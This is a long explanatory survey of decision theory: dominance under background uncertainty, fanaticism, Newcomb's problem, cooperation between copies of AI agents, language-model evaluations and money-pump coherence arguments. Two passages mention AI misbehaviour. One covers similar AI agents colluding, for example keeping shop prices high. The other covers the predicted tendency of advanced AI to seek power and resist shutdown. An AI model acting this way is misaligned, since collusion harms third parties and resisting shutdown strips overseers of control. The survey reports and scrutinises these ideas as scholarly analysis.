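| A St. Petersburg ticket, or one that always pays 1 more | Either, since both are infinite | The ticket that pays more |
| A 1% or a 10% chance of an infinite payoff, with 10 otherwise | Either, since both are infinite | The 10% chance |
| The Pasadena game, or the same game with 1 added to every payoff | No verdict | The game with 1 added |

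The *Pasadena game* is a variant of the coin game in which gains alternate with losses. Weighted by their probabilities, the payoffs are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, and their sum depends on the order in which one adds them. The game therefore has no well-defined expected value, but adding 1 to every payoff clearly improves it.

In ordinary cases, however, dominance alone seems to permit too much. It would let an agent choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney agrees that a complete theory should rule this out. He adds that the usual axioms of expected utility do not rule it out either, because they allow any utility function that rises with the number of lives saved. His solution is to take account of background uncertainty.

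### How background uncertainty creates dominance

Tarsney divides an option's payoff into a *simple payoff*, which comes from the choice itself, and a *background payoff*, which the agent gets whatever it chooses. For someone choosing a retirement fund, the simple payoff is what the fund will be worth, and the background payoff is the value of everything else they will own. He assumes that the option's payoff is the sum of the two, and that the background payoff is independent of both the choice and its simple payoff.

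Suppose an agent can have a sure gain of 1 or a 50% chance of 3. The gamble has the higher expected value, 1.5, but doesn't dominate, because it is less likely to pay at least 1. Now add a background payoff X. To reach a total of t, an agent with the sure gain needs X to be at least t − 1. An agent with the gamble needs at least t − 3 if it wins and at least t if it loses. Winning and losing are equally likely, so the gamble has at least as good a chance of reaching t when

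P(t − 3 ≤ X < t − 1) ≥ P(t − 1 ≤ X < t).

The interval on the left is twice as long as the one on the right, so the condition holds unless X is much more likely to fall in the shorter interval.

Let X have a Laplace (double-exponential) distribution centred on 0, with density e^(−|x|/b)/(2b). The scale b measures how spread out it is. The condition is hardest to meet to the left of the peak, where the density rises by a factor of e^(1/b) for each unit. Writing y for e^(−1/b), the condition there becomes

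y(1 − y²) ≥ 1 − y, or, after dividing by 1 − y, y² + y ≥ 1.

This holds when y is at least (√5 − 1)/2 (about 0.618), which means b is at least about 2.08, and the gamble then stochastically dominates the sure gain. A b of 2.08 represents modest uncertainty, since X then has an even chance of falling within 1.44 of the centre.

Now replace the gamble with a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,500, which has the same expected value of 1.5. The condition becomes

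0.001 × (y − y^1500) ≥ 0.999 × (1 − y),

and b must be at least about 1,715. The agent needs over 800 times as much background uncertainty before it has to take the long shot.

If X has a normal distribution, no amount of spread is enough, even for the 50% chance of 3. The density changes by a larger factor per unit further down the left tail, so the shorter interval eventually becomes more likely. With a standard deviation of 10, the sure gain has the better chance of reaching t once t is about 47 or more below the centre. With a standard deviation of 100, t has to be about 4,800 or more below the centre.

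### A sufficient and a necessary condition

Tarsney proves two general results. For options O and P, let Δ(x) be the chance that O's simple payoff is at least x, minus the same chance for P. Let Δ⁺(x) equal Δ(x) where that is positive and 0 elsewhere, and let Δ⁻(x) be the size of Δ(x) where it is negative and 0 elsewhere. Let β be the density of the background payoff. Then O stochastically dominates P if

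∫ Δ⁺(x) dx / ∫ Δ⁻(x) dx > r,

where r is the largest ratio between the values of β at two points no further apart than the best and worst simple payoffs. In words, O's total advantage must exceed its total disadvantage by a larger factor than the background density can vary over that range. Whenever O has the higher expected value, the left side is above 1. Stretching the background brings r down towards 1, provided that β has *large tails*, which means that |β′(x)|/β(x) never exceeds some finite limit. With enough uncertainty of this kind, any option with a higher expected value comes to dominate.

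The necessary condition is that O can dominate P only if

max Δ(x) > max over x of ∫ Δ⁻(x − y) β(y) dy.

The left side is O's largest advantage in the chance of reaching any one level of simple payoff. The right side is the largest loss of probability at any one level of total payoff, leaving O's advantages aside. In a long shot, the left side is the probability of the prize, whatever its size, so if that probability is too low, no prize is large enough.

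| Scale b of the Laplace background | 50% chance of 3 | 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition holds | At any b | Above about 499 |
| The gamble dominates a sure 1 | From about 2.08 | From about 1,715 |
| Sufficient condition holds | Above about 4.33 | Above about 3,700 |

Tarsney's example compares doing nothing with a gamble that causes one death with probability 0.5 and saves two lives with probability p. The gamble has the higher expected value if p is above 0.25. With a Laplace background that has a 95% chance of falling within 500 lives of its centre, the gamble dominates if p is above about 0.2523. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, it would have the higher expected value if p were above 0.00025, but it would dominate only if p were above about 0.0030.

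These results also matter to someone who rejects Tarsney's theory, because every utility function that rises with the total payoff gives a dominant option higher expected utility. Once b reaches 2.08, even a very risk-averse expected-utility maximiser therefore has to take the 50% chance of 3.

For the mugging, the same method gives the most that an agent must give up for a chance p of an unlimited reward. With a Laplace background of scale b, this is −b × ln(1 − p), or roughly b × p when p is small. If b is 10^9 and p is 10^−20, the agent must give up only 10^−11, so it may keep a wallet worth 5. If b is 10^21, it must hand the wallet over. Tarsney's theory therefore protects an agent from the mugger only if the agent's background uncertainty is small enough. He suggests 10^9 lives as a conservative minimum for our uncertainty about the value of the universe, and argues that the true figure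 is much larger.

Tarsney accepts this. He thinks the case against choosing dominated options is far stronger than our intuitions about long shots. If some of these gambles turn out to dominate, he would count that as an important discovery, not an objection.

### Value that the choice cannot change

Tarsney uses a story to explain why an agent's uncertainty about distant galaxies could determine whether it must take a risk here, which seems strange at first. Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500, and either choice seems reasonable. Then he learns that a box will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a very spread-out distribution. Because the box may cancel out the 100 years, he can no longer choose them for the guarantee of at least 100. The gamble now gives him a better chance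 of reaching any total he might care about. Tarsney argues that the same holds when other people's welfare takes the place of the box, as long as only the total matters.

The story is persuasive, but it raises a difficulty. Suppose Methuselah could look in the box before choosing. Whatever number he saw, neither option would dominate, so he could take the 100 years. If he knows that he would always do so, looking first gives him exactly the prospects that his theory forbids him to choose without looking. He would therefore have a reason to avoid free information. An expected-utility maximiser whose choice doesn't affect the box never has such a reason, because it can always ignore what it learns.

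### Are the tails large enough?

Tarsney gives three arguments for large tails. First, thin tails would require an agent to be strangely confident far out in the tails, considering one total value for the universe vastly more likely than a total just one unit further out, with no evidence to favour either. Second, the universe may be far larger than the part we can observe, and a standard assumption about its curvature gives a very heavy-tailed distribution for its size. Third, an agent unsure which distribution is right should average them, and the average has tails as heavy as the heaviest one's.

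This last argument needs only a small chance that the background has heavier tails than a normal distribution. If the background has a 99.9% chance of following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and a 0.1% chance of following a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10, the 50% chance of 3 dominates the sure gain. If the normal distribution were certain, it would not, even though the expected values would be the same. This sensitivity is also a weakness. Tarsney wants to free agents from being ruled by minute probabilities, yet whether his theory requires the gamble can depend on the shape of the distribution in regions that the agent will almost certainly never reach.

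Independence is another demanding assumption. An agent unsure how much animal suffering matters is unsure both about the total value in the world and about how much good it would do by helping animals, so its background and simple payoffs are not independent.

An agent with a narrow goal may lack suitable background uncertainty. Suppose its background payoff has a minimum possible value, m. A sure gain of 1 then guarantees a total of at least m + 1. A gamble that might pay nothing does not, so it cannot dominate the sure gain. This applies to any agent whose score has a minimum, such as one scored by rows cleared in Tetris or by a hotel rating from 0 to 10. Tarsney suggests that even a purely self-interested agent plausibly has large-tailed uncertainty, because it cannot be sure which distribution is right. That reply works only if the agent's welfare could be arbitrarily bad. His case is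 much stronger for agents that care about the total value in the world.

### When either option is permitted

A machine permitted to choose either option still has to choose one. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to leave a choice undefined whenever neither option dominates, and recommends dominance only as a backup for when expected values fail. This works for the Pasadena game, but in the mugging the expected utility of paying is finite and positive, so the backup never applies and the agent pays. An agent that first rejects dominated options and then maximises expected utility among the rest will also pay. To be able to refuse, the agent needs some other way of choosing between permitted options.

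Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer a policy of always maximising expected value when they consider a long series of decisions together. Over 100 independent choices, the probability is above 99.9% that always taking the 50% chance of 3 yields more than always taking the sure 1. The argument is weaker for long shots. An agent that took the 1-in-1,000 chance 100 times would have about a 90% chance of winning nothing, and no realistic series is long enough to make a win likely when the chance is 10^−20. Zhao's argument and Tarsney's therefore support expected value most strongly in much the same cases.

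### The case for following expected value

Some philosophers think an agent should accept these gambles. They call this view *fanaticism*, and it holds that any sure good is worth giving up for any chance above zero of a greater good, provided the greater good is large enough. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives are worse.

*Summary*, a digest of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out one of his arguments. A 0.999999 chance of a vastly greater good seems better than a sure good, and a 0.999999² chance of something vastly greater again seems better still. If every such step is an improvement, and improvements add up (*transitivity*), the agent should prefer a lottery with almost no chance of success to the sure good it started with. The chance falls below one in 1,000 after about 6.9 million steps.

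Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that every response has a drawback. The agent can accept the whole chain and stake everything on a tiny chance. It can refuse some step, and so turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in probability. Or it can accept each step but reject the conclusion, which means giving up transitivity. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds Beckstead and Thomas's arguments for and against fanaticism compelling, and notes that they do not take a side.

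Wilkinson also objects that agents who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends an argument of this kind against objections by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell. Tarsney's dominance theory has a version of the problem Wilkinson raises, since its requirements can depend on how uncertain the agent is about such remote events.

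### Bounded utility and ignored probabilities

An expected-utility maximiser can resist the mugger if its utility function has an upper limit. Suppose the utility of a total payoff x ≥ 0 is x/(x + 100), which never reaches 1. A 10^−20 chance of any reward then adds less than 10^−20 to expected utility, and the St. Petersburg game has a finite expected utility.

The drawback is excessive caution when things are going well. This agent prefers a sure 10,000, with a utility of 0.9901, to a 99% chance of any prize, however large. Its choices also depend on the background in the way Wilkinson describes. If the rest of the world contributes nothing, it takes a sure 1 over a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,500. If the rest of the world contributes 10 million, some of which might be the welfare of ancient Egyptians, its utility function is almost straight over the relevant range, and it takes the long shot.

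Tarsney's 2023 paper adds that bounded utility protects less than it appears to. In voting, or in reducing the risk of human extinction, an agent more often makes a small change to a probability that is already substantial than chooses between a certainty and a tiny chance, which is the case people usually picture. Suppose the outcome is 1,000,000 with probability 0.999 and 0 otherwise. The agent can add 1 to the outcome either way, or raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9991. With the bounded utility function above, raising the probability is about ten times as valuable. Yet if the same agent otherwise had nothing, it would take a sure 1 over a 1-in-10,000 chance of 1,000,000.

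Another remedy is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. In a lottery with a million equally likely results, this could mean ignoring all of them. Tarsney mentions more refined versions that avoid this problem, but other problems are harder to avoid. The agent's choice can depend on whether it counts two similar outcomes as one or as two. The agent is also indifferent between two options if the only advantage of one is a negligible chance of an extra benefit, so it may choose a dominated option. A program that ignores a one-in-a-million risk of disaster in each of a million independent decisions has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster.

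*Tail discounting* ignores the best and worst extremes of an option's probability distribution. Tarsney argues that it can be just as fanatical as expected value about small changes to intermediate probabilities, because those changes fall outside the extremes it ignores. Bounded utility is the better remedy, because an agent that maximises expected utility never chooses a dominated option if its utility, though bounded, always rises with the payoff.

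### Why a ban on long shots goes in a circle

Tarsney also proves that no reasonable theory can reject every trade of this kind. Suppose an agent always prefers some fixed improvement in every outcome to moving a small probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however much better the good outcome is. For simplicity, let the improvement be 1 and the small probability be 25%. The agent faces five options whose payoffs depend on four equally likely states.

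| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each option adds 1 in every state to the one above it, then takes 5 away in a single state. Under the agent's rule, every step is an improvement, so it prefers P4 to P3, P3 to P2, P2 to P1 and P1 to P0. But P0 gives 5 for certain and P4 gives only 4, so the agent also prefers P0 to P4, which makes its preferences cyclic.

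The construction works for any threshold, with more states and larger losses. It assumes only that every outcome could be better, that a sure better outcome is preferable to a sure worse one, and that preferences should not go in a circle. With a threshold of 10^−15, the circle could need at least 10^15 steps, making the agent hard to exploit. Tarsney still considers the circularity a very serious problem.

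He doesn't conclude that agents must be fanatical. The argument for even a weak form of fanaticism needs more contentious premises, including that an agent must rank every pair of options. He recommends allowing incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs unranked even after a slight improvement to one of them. An agent with such preferences may accept some long shots and decline others without being committed to a general rule for or against them.

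## Newcomb's problem and the choice against a copy

Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong when the agent's choice is connected to the state it ends up in. Many decisions are like this, unlike the St. Petersburg game, where the coin lands heads half the time whether or not anyone buys a ticket.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he doesn't study. Suppose passing has a utility of 10 for him and studying has a utility of −1.

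| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | −1 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

Not studying is better by 1 whether the student passes or fails, but studying makes passing more likely. If he has an 80% chance of passing with study and 30% without, studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7, and not studying has 0.3 × 10 = 3.

The student has ignored act-state independence, the condition that the agent's choice does not change how likely each state is. Write P(s | A) for the probability of state s given that the agent chooses A, and u(A, s) for the utility of A in that state. The expected utility of A minus that of B is then

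Σ P(s | A) · [u(A, s) − u(B, s)] + Σ [P(s | A) − P(s | B)] · u(B, s).

The first sum compares the options state by state, and it cannot be negative if A dominates B. The second sum measures how much the choice changes the probabilities of the states. It is zero when act-state independence holds, so expected utility then favours the dominant option. If A is the option of not studying, the first sum is 1 and the second is −5.

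The student can repair his argument by redefining the states so that each one specifies what every act would lead to, as in Karni and Vierø's construction.

| | Would pass either way | Would pass only by studying | Would fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Probability* | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Study | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Studying doesn't change which of these states he is in. Neither option dominates now, and the expected utilities are still 7 and 3.

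### The two boxes

In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) presented a case that no such repair settles. He named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who thought of it. A being that is extremely good at predicting your choices has set out two boxes. The transparent one contains $1,000. The opaque one contains $1,000,000 if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The being has already made its prediction and filled the boxes, and you know all this.

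| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more in each column. The being has already made its prediction and your choice cannot change it, so this looks like a sound use of dominance, unlike the student's.

Now suppose that the being is right with probability p whichever option you take, and that utility equals the amount won. The expected values, given each choice, are

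one box: p × 1,000,000

both boxes: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p.

Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p is more than 1,001,000. The being's accuracy, p, must therefore be above 50.05%, only slightly better than a coin toss. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) gives the expected values at 99% accuracy as $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

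Under this calculation, taking one box is better if it raises the probability of finding the million by more than 0.1 percentage points. A being that predicted "one box" for everybody would be right about all the one-boxers, but your choice would be no evidence about what was in the box, so taking both would be better.

Dividing the states differently gives another table.

| | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
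|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Here neither option dominates, and the probability of each state is the same whichever option you take, so your choice is no evidence about the state. It does causally influence the state, because the being has already made its prediction and your choice determines whether that prediction is right. In the first table, the choice is strong evidence about the state but has no causal influence on it. Which table satisfies act-state independence, and therefore whether the dominance argument repeats the student's mistake, depends on whether independence means a lack of causal influence or a lack of evidence.

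### Causal and evidential expected utility

The same ambiguity affects expected utility. *Evidential* expected utility weights each outcome by the probability of the state conditional on the act, as in the calculation above. *Causal* expected utility instead uses the probability that the state would hold if the agent performed the act. Robert Stalnaker proposed this change in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978.

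Let q be your probability that the million is in the opaque box. You cannot influence this, so the causal calculation uses the same q for both options:

one box: q × 1,000,000

both boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q, the same result that dominance gives. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) still introduces the problem as a conflict between dominance and expected-utility maximisation. That was a natural description in 1969, when, according to *Preface to this edition* (2016), most philosophers knew Richard Jeffrey's theory, which uses conditional probabilities. But an agent can maximise expected utility and take both boxes, so the real disagreement is about which probabilities to use when calculating expected utility.

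The two calculations give the same answer for the student, since studying is evidence of passing only because it helps the student pass. They can give different answers when an act and a state have a common cause. In the *Smoking Lesion*, a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a liking for smoking and cancer. Smoking is then evidence of cancer without causing it. An agent that enjoys smoking maximises causal expected utility by smoking, but it seems to maximise evidential expected utility by abstaining, which looks like refusing a pleasure just to avoid bad news.

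Evidentialists usually reply with the "tickle defence". The lesion presumably influences the choice through a craving, which the smoker can feel. Once she has taken the craving into account, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she can maximise evidential expected utility and still smoke. The defence works well for the lesion but less well for the boxes, because the being may have predicted your whole course of reasoning, including what you do after examining your own inclinations.

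### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers argue that two-boxing is not the rational choice because the people who do it end up with less money on average. Suppose 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and the being predicts 99% of each group correctly. The one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and the two-boxers with $11,000.

Causal theorists answer that the being rewards irrational people. Their reply is clearer when the comparison takes account of what was in the box.

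| Opaque box | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Empty | 10 people, $0 each | 990 people, $1,000 each |

Two-boxers did better in each row. They are poorer on average because the being gave most of them an empty box, which no later choice could have filled. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would want you to take both boxes, whatever she saw. One-boxers can accept every figure in this table and still object that comparing the two groups within a row is unfair, because an agent deciding what to do can expect to be in the upper row if it takes one box and in the lower row if it takes both.

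Another argument for causal decision theory concerns the value of information. If an evidential agent looks in the opaque box before choosing, it will take both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. If the being foresees this with 99% accuracy, looking lowers the agent's expected value from $990,000 to $11,000, so the agent would pay a great deal not to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

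Some one-boxers think a perfect predictor would settle the question, because the choice would then be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Howard Sobel replied that a person who takes one box would still have done better by taking both. He seems to assume the point at issue, since evidentialists deny that an outcome with zero probability should count in the comparison.

In a 2020 survey cited in Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that a new account is needed, because Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory but examples by Arif Ahmed support evidential decision theory.

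Both sides can agree on more about what kind of agent to be. Someone who expects to meet the being can try to become a person who takes one box. This influences the prediction, so causal theorists can recommend it, while still holding that it is irrational to leave the $1,000 behind later. An engineer who writes an agent's program before the being inspects it is in the same position. By the causal calculation, at 99% accuracy, a one-boxing program is worth $990,000 and a two-boxing program $11,000. But an agent that reasoned causally, running after the prediction, would calculate that it should take both boxes, so the engineer has a reason to give it some other rule.

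According to the Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem*, an agent that follows a *logical decision theory* decides as though it were choosing the output of its decision algorithm. The being's prediction depends on that output, so the agent takes one box, but whether the agent has a lesion does not depend on it, so the agent smokes. *Functional decision theory* is one version. All of these theories have difficulty explaining what would have been true if a fixed program had given a different output from the one it gives.

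### Two copies of one program

A copy of a program is a very good predictor of what the program will do, so an almost infallible predictor is less far-fetched than it may sound. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
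| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting dominates, but two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Gibbard and Harper observed, as did Lewis, that if the players think exactly alike, each faces a Newcomb problem in which the other player's act takes the place of the prediction.

Suppose both players are copies of one deterministic program with identical inputs. They must act alike, so only the outcomes (2, 2) and (1, 1) can occur. Evidential expected utility therefore recommends cooperating. In the causal calculation, if q is the probability that the other copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 2q + 1. Two causal reasoners therefore defect and get 1 each, even if both can foresee this. A developer who writes the program for both copies and wants the highest total should make it cooperate, since the developer's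 choice influences both players.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* why this is a practical question for AI agents. Many agents run on the same language model, partly because users tend to choose from the few most capable models. Even models from different companies have overlapping training data and often make similar errors. People, by contrast, rarely face someone whose decisions are so closely tied to their own. Exact copies are still uncommon because they must share the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

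For agents that are similar but not identical, whether to cooperate depends on what each assumes the other will do when their similarity doesn't lead them to the same choice. Suppose it leads the other agent to make the same choice with probability s. If the other agent otherwise does the opposite, the expected payoff is 2s for cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) for defecting, so cooperating is better when s is above 3/4. If it otherwise defects, the expected payoff is still 2s for cooperating but 1 for defecting, and the threshold falls to 1/2.

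Kundu and colleagues propose a model in which all players start with the same strategy. A player considering a switch assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability b and will otherwise keep the original strategy. A strategy is stable if no such switch would raise the player's expected payoff. When b is 0, this is the ordinary *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. When b is 1, only the best strategy that everyone could share is stable. In the dilemma above, switching from mutual defection to cooperation gives an expected payoff of 2b instead of 1, and switching from mutual cooperation to defection gives 3 − 2b instead of 2. So cooperation is the only stable strategy when b is above 1/2.

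They also prove that in any symmetric game with n players, the payoff from a stable strategy falls short of the payoff from the best shared strategy by at most a fraction 1 − b^(n−1) of the range of payoffs. If b is 0.9, that limit is 10% for two players and 34% for five. The model describes how agents might reason and does not refute the causal theorist, who would defect at any b. Cooperation between agents can also harm others. For example, two similar agents that set prices for competing shops could cooperate by keeping prices high.

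### Newcomb-like questions for language models

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and others released a dataset of Newcomb-like questions that tests a language model's capability separately from its attitude. Capability questions test whether a model can work out what causal or evidential decision theory recommends in a given case. Attitude questions test which theory's answers the model favours. Both are needed because a model that takes one box might have misunderstood the problem rather than favoured evidential theory. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be more favourable to evidential theory.

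Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored nearly perfectly on capability but did not come close to endorsing every evidential answer. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 denied endorsing evidential decision theory.

The trend may not be towards evidential decision theory specifically. In comments on that post, members of the dataset's team explained that evidential and functional decision theory give the same answer to almost all of the dataset's questions, so the results fit either theory. The dataset has very few problems like the Smoking Lesion and a few like *Parfit's hitchhiker*, in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. Functional decision theory recommends paying,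 but an ordinary evidential agent that has already reached town has no reason to pay.

The team also looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. On 13 of them, evidential and functional decision theory gave the same answer, so the model departed from both. One of these 13 resembled the Smoking Lesion, and Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, which neither theory recommends if the tickle defence is sound. This counts against the idea that the model consistently follows functional decision theory. Some other attitude questions measured the wrong thing. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent reason more causally, and the question is whether it must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which the dataset scores as causal, though a committed evidentialist could easily give the same answer.

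A correlation between ability and attitude also doesn't show that the favoured theory is correct. Capable models may have learned from many of the same arguments, and a model's answers to a questionnaire may differ from its choices in a game.

### Language models facing a similar player

Kundu and colleagues put nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, with ten runs at each level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

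| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, which it reaches between 60% and 80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% of runs at 80% similarity, then falls to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every level and cooperates slightly more as similarity rises |

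From their written reasoning, most of the cooperating models seem to have been pursuing their own payoff. They often treated the score as the probability that the other player would choose as they did, and seldom cited the welfare of both players. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as a causal theorist would, even when the score was 100%. Another language model classified these explanations, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its choice.

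Other results cast doubt on whether the models were using careful evidential reasoning. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In a further test of five models, some prompts said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score is no evidence of how anyone will play, so evidential expected utility gives no reason to cooperate because of it. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the score was meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%.

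Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. Mutual defection gives a payoff of 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When the scores measured how often two models agreed about moral dilemmas, the average payoff was 1.73. When they measured agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it was 1.02, because the answers differed so much that the models nearly always defected. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning on that exam, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

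A high similarity score can still be a bad guide to this choice. GPT 5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were among the models that scored as similar on most of the tests, but GPT 5.4 mini defects regardless of the score. If Gemini 3 Flash cooperates on the basis of the score, it gets 0 and GPT 5.4 mini gets 3.

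## Whether avoiding dominated choices requires maximising expected utility

Causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to calculate expected utility, but both think an agent should maximise it. According to a well-known argument about advanced AI, capable agents will behave like expected-utility maximisers even if nobody designs them to. The argument is that an agent that does not maximise expected utility can make a series of choices that leaves it worse off, by its own preferences, than another series it could have chosen, and that capable agents will avoid such losses.

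*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) traces the argument to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. People who accept it often go on to predict that advanced AI will seek power and resources and resist being shut down. But *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that the theorems people cite do not show that avoiding dominated choices requires maximising expected utility.

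### Two money pumps

A *money pump* is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, although together they make it lose something it values and gain nothing. Bales describes an agent that prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It starts with an apple and pays a penny for each swap. After three swaps it has an apple again and is three pence poorer.

An agent that knows these three offers are coming can avoid a dominated outcome by working backwards. It would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending up with an apple instead of a banana. It prefers the banana, so it stops after one swap.

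However, working backwards can also cause a loss. Suppose the same agent faces these choices:

1. Pay a penny for an apple and stop, or go on.
2. Take a free carrot and stop, or go on.
3. Take a free banana or a free apple.

At step 3 the agent would take the banana. At step 2 it would therefore be choosing between a carrot and a banana, and would take the carrot. So at step 1 it is choosing between a carrot and an apple that costs a penny. It buys the apple, which it could have had for free at step 3. This pump is *forcing*, because the agent's preferences require each of these choices.

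The second kind of pump works on incomplete preferences. In Thornley's example, someone prefers a Fabergé egg plus a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), but has no preference between either of these and their long-lost wedding album (B).

The agent starts with A+ and knows that it can trade A+ for B, and then B for A.

| Plan | What the agent ends up with |
|---|---|
| Make no trade | A+ |
| Make the first trade only | B |
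| Make both trades | A |

Neither trade goes against its preferences, so it might make both and end up with A when it could have kept A+. An expected-utility maximiser would never do this. It would make the first trade only if B's utility were at least as high as A+'s. B's utility would then be higher than A's, so the maximiser would refuse the second trade.

Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997. It is *non-forcing*, because the agent could also refuse either trade without going against its preferences.

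### What the theorems prove

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
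- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

This theorem doesn't mention dominated choices. Thornley finds similar gaps in the other results that people cite.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | A link between breaking the axioms and dominated choices |
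| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any mention of preferences or dominated choices |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that leave every circumstance possible | Agents with incomplete or intransitive preferences, which the theorem excludes |

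The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. It resembles Cheng and Börgers's result from the first section, and both take the utility of every outcome as given.

Money-pump arguments could fill the gap by showing that agents lose out if they break the axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers one for each axiom in a 2022 book, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Bales adds that the argument for continuity does not involve a guaranteed loss. The agent in that argument will pay a penny to avoid any risk of a bad outcome, however small. This may be unwise, but the agent does avoid the risk in exchange for the penny.

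A commenter on Thornley's post replied that theorems about money pumps do exist and proved a simple one. Let P(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from world x to world y, where a negative amount means that the agent would have to receive money. If P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both positive, P(z, x) must be negative. Otherwise the agent would pay to go from x to y to z and back to x. Thornley answered that this rules out only cycles. The commenter had already noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because P gives an amount for every pair of worlds. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a later post, states the disputed claim more precisely and argues that it is false in general.

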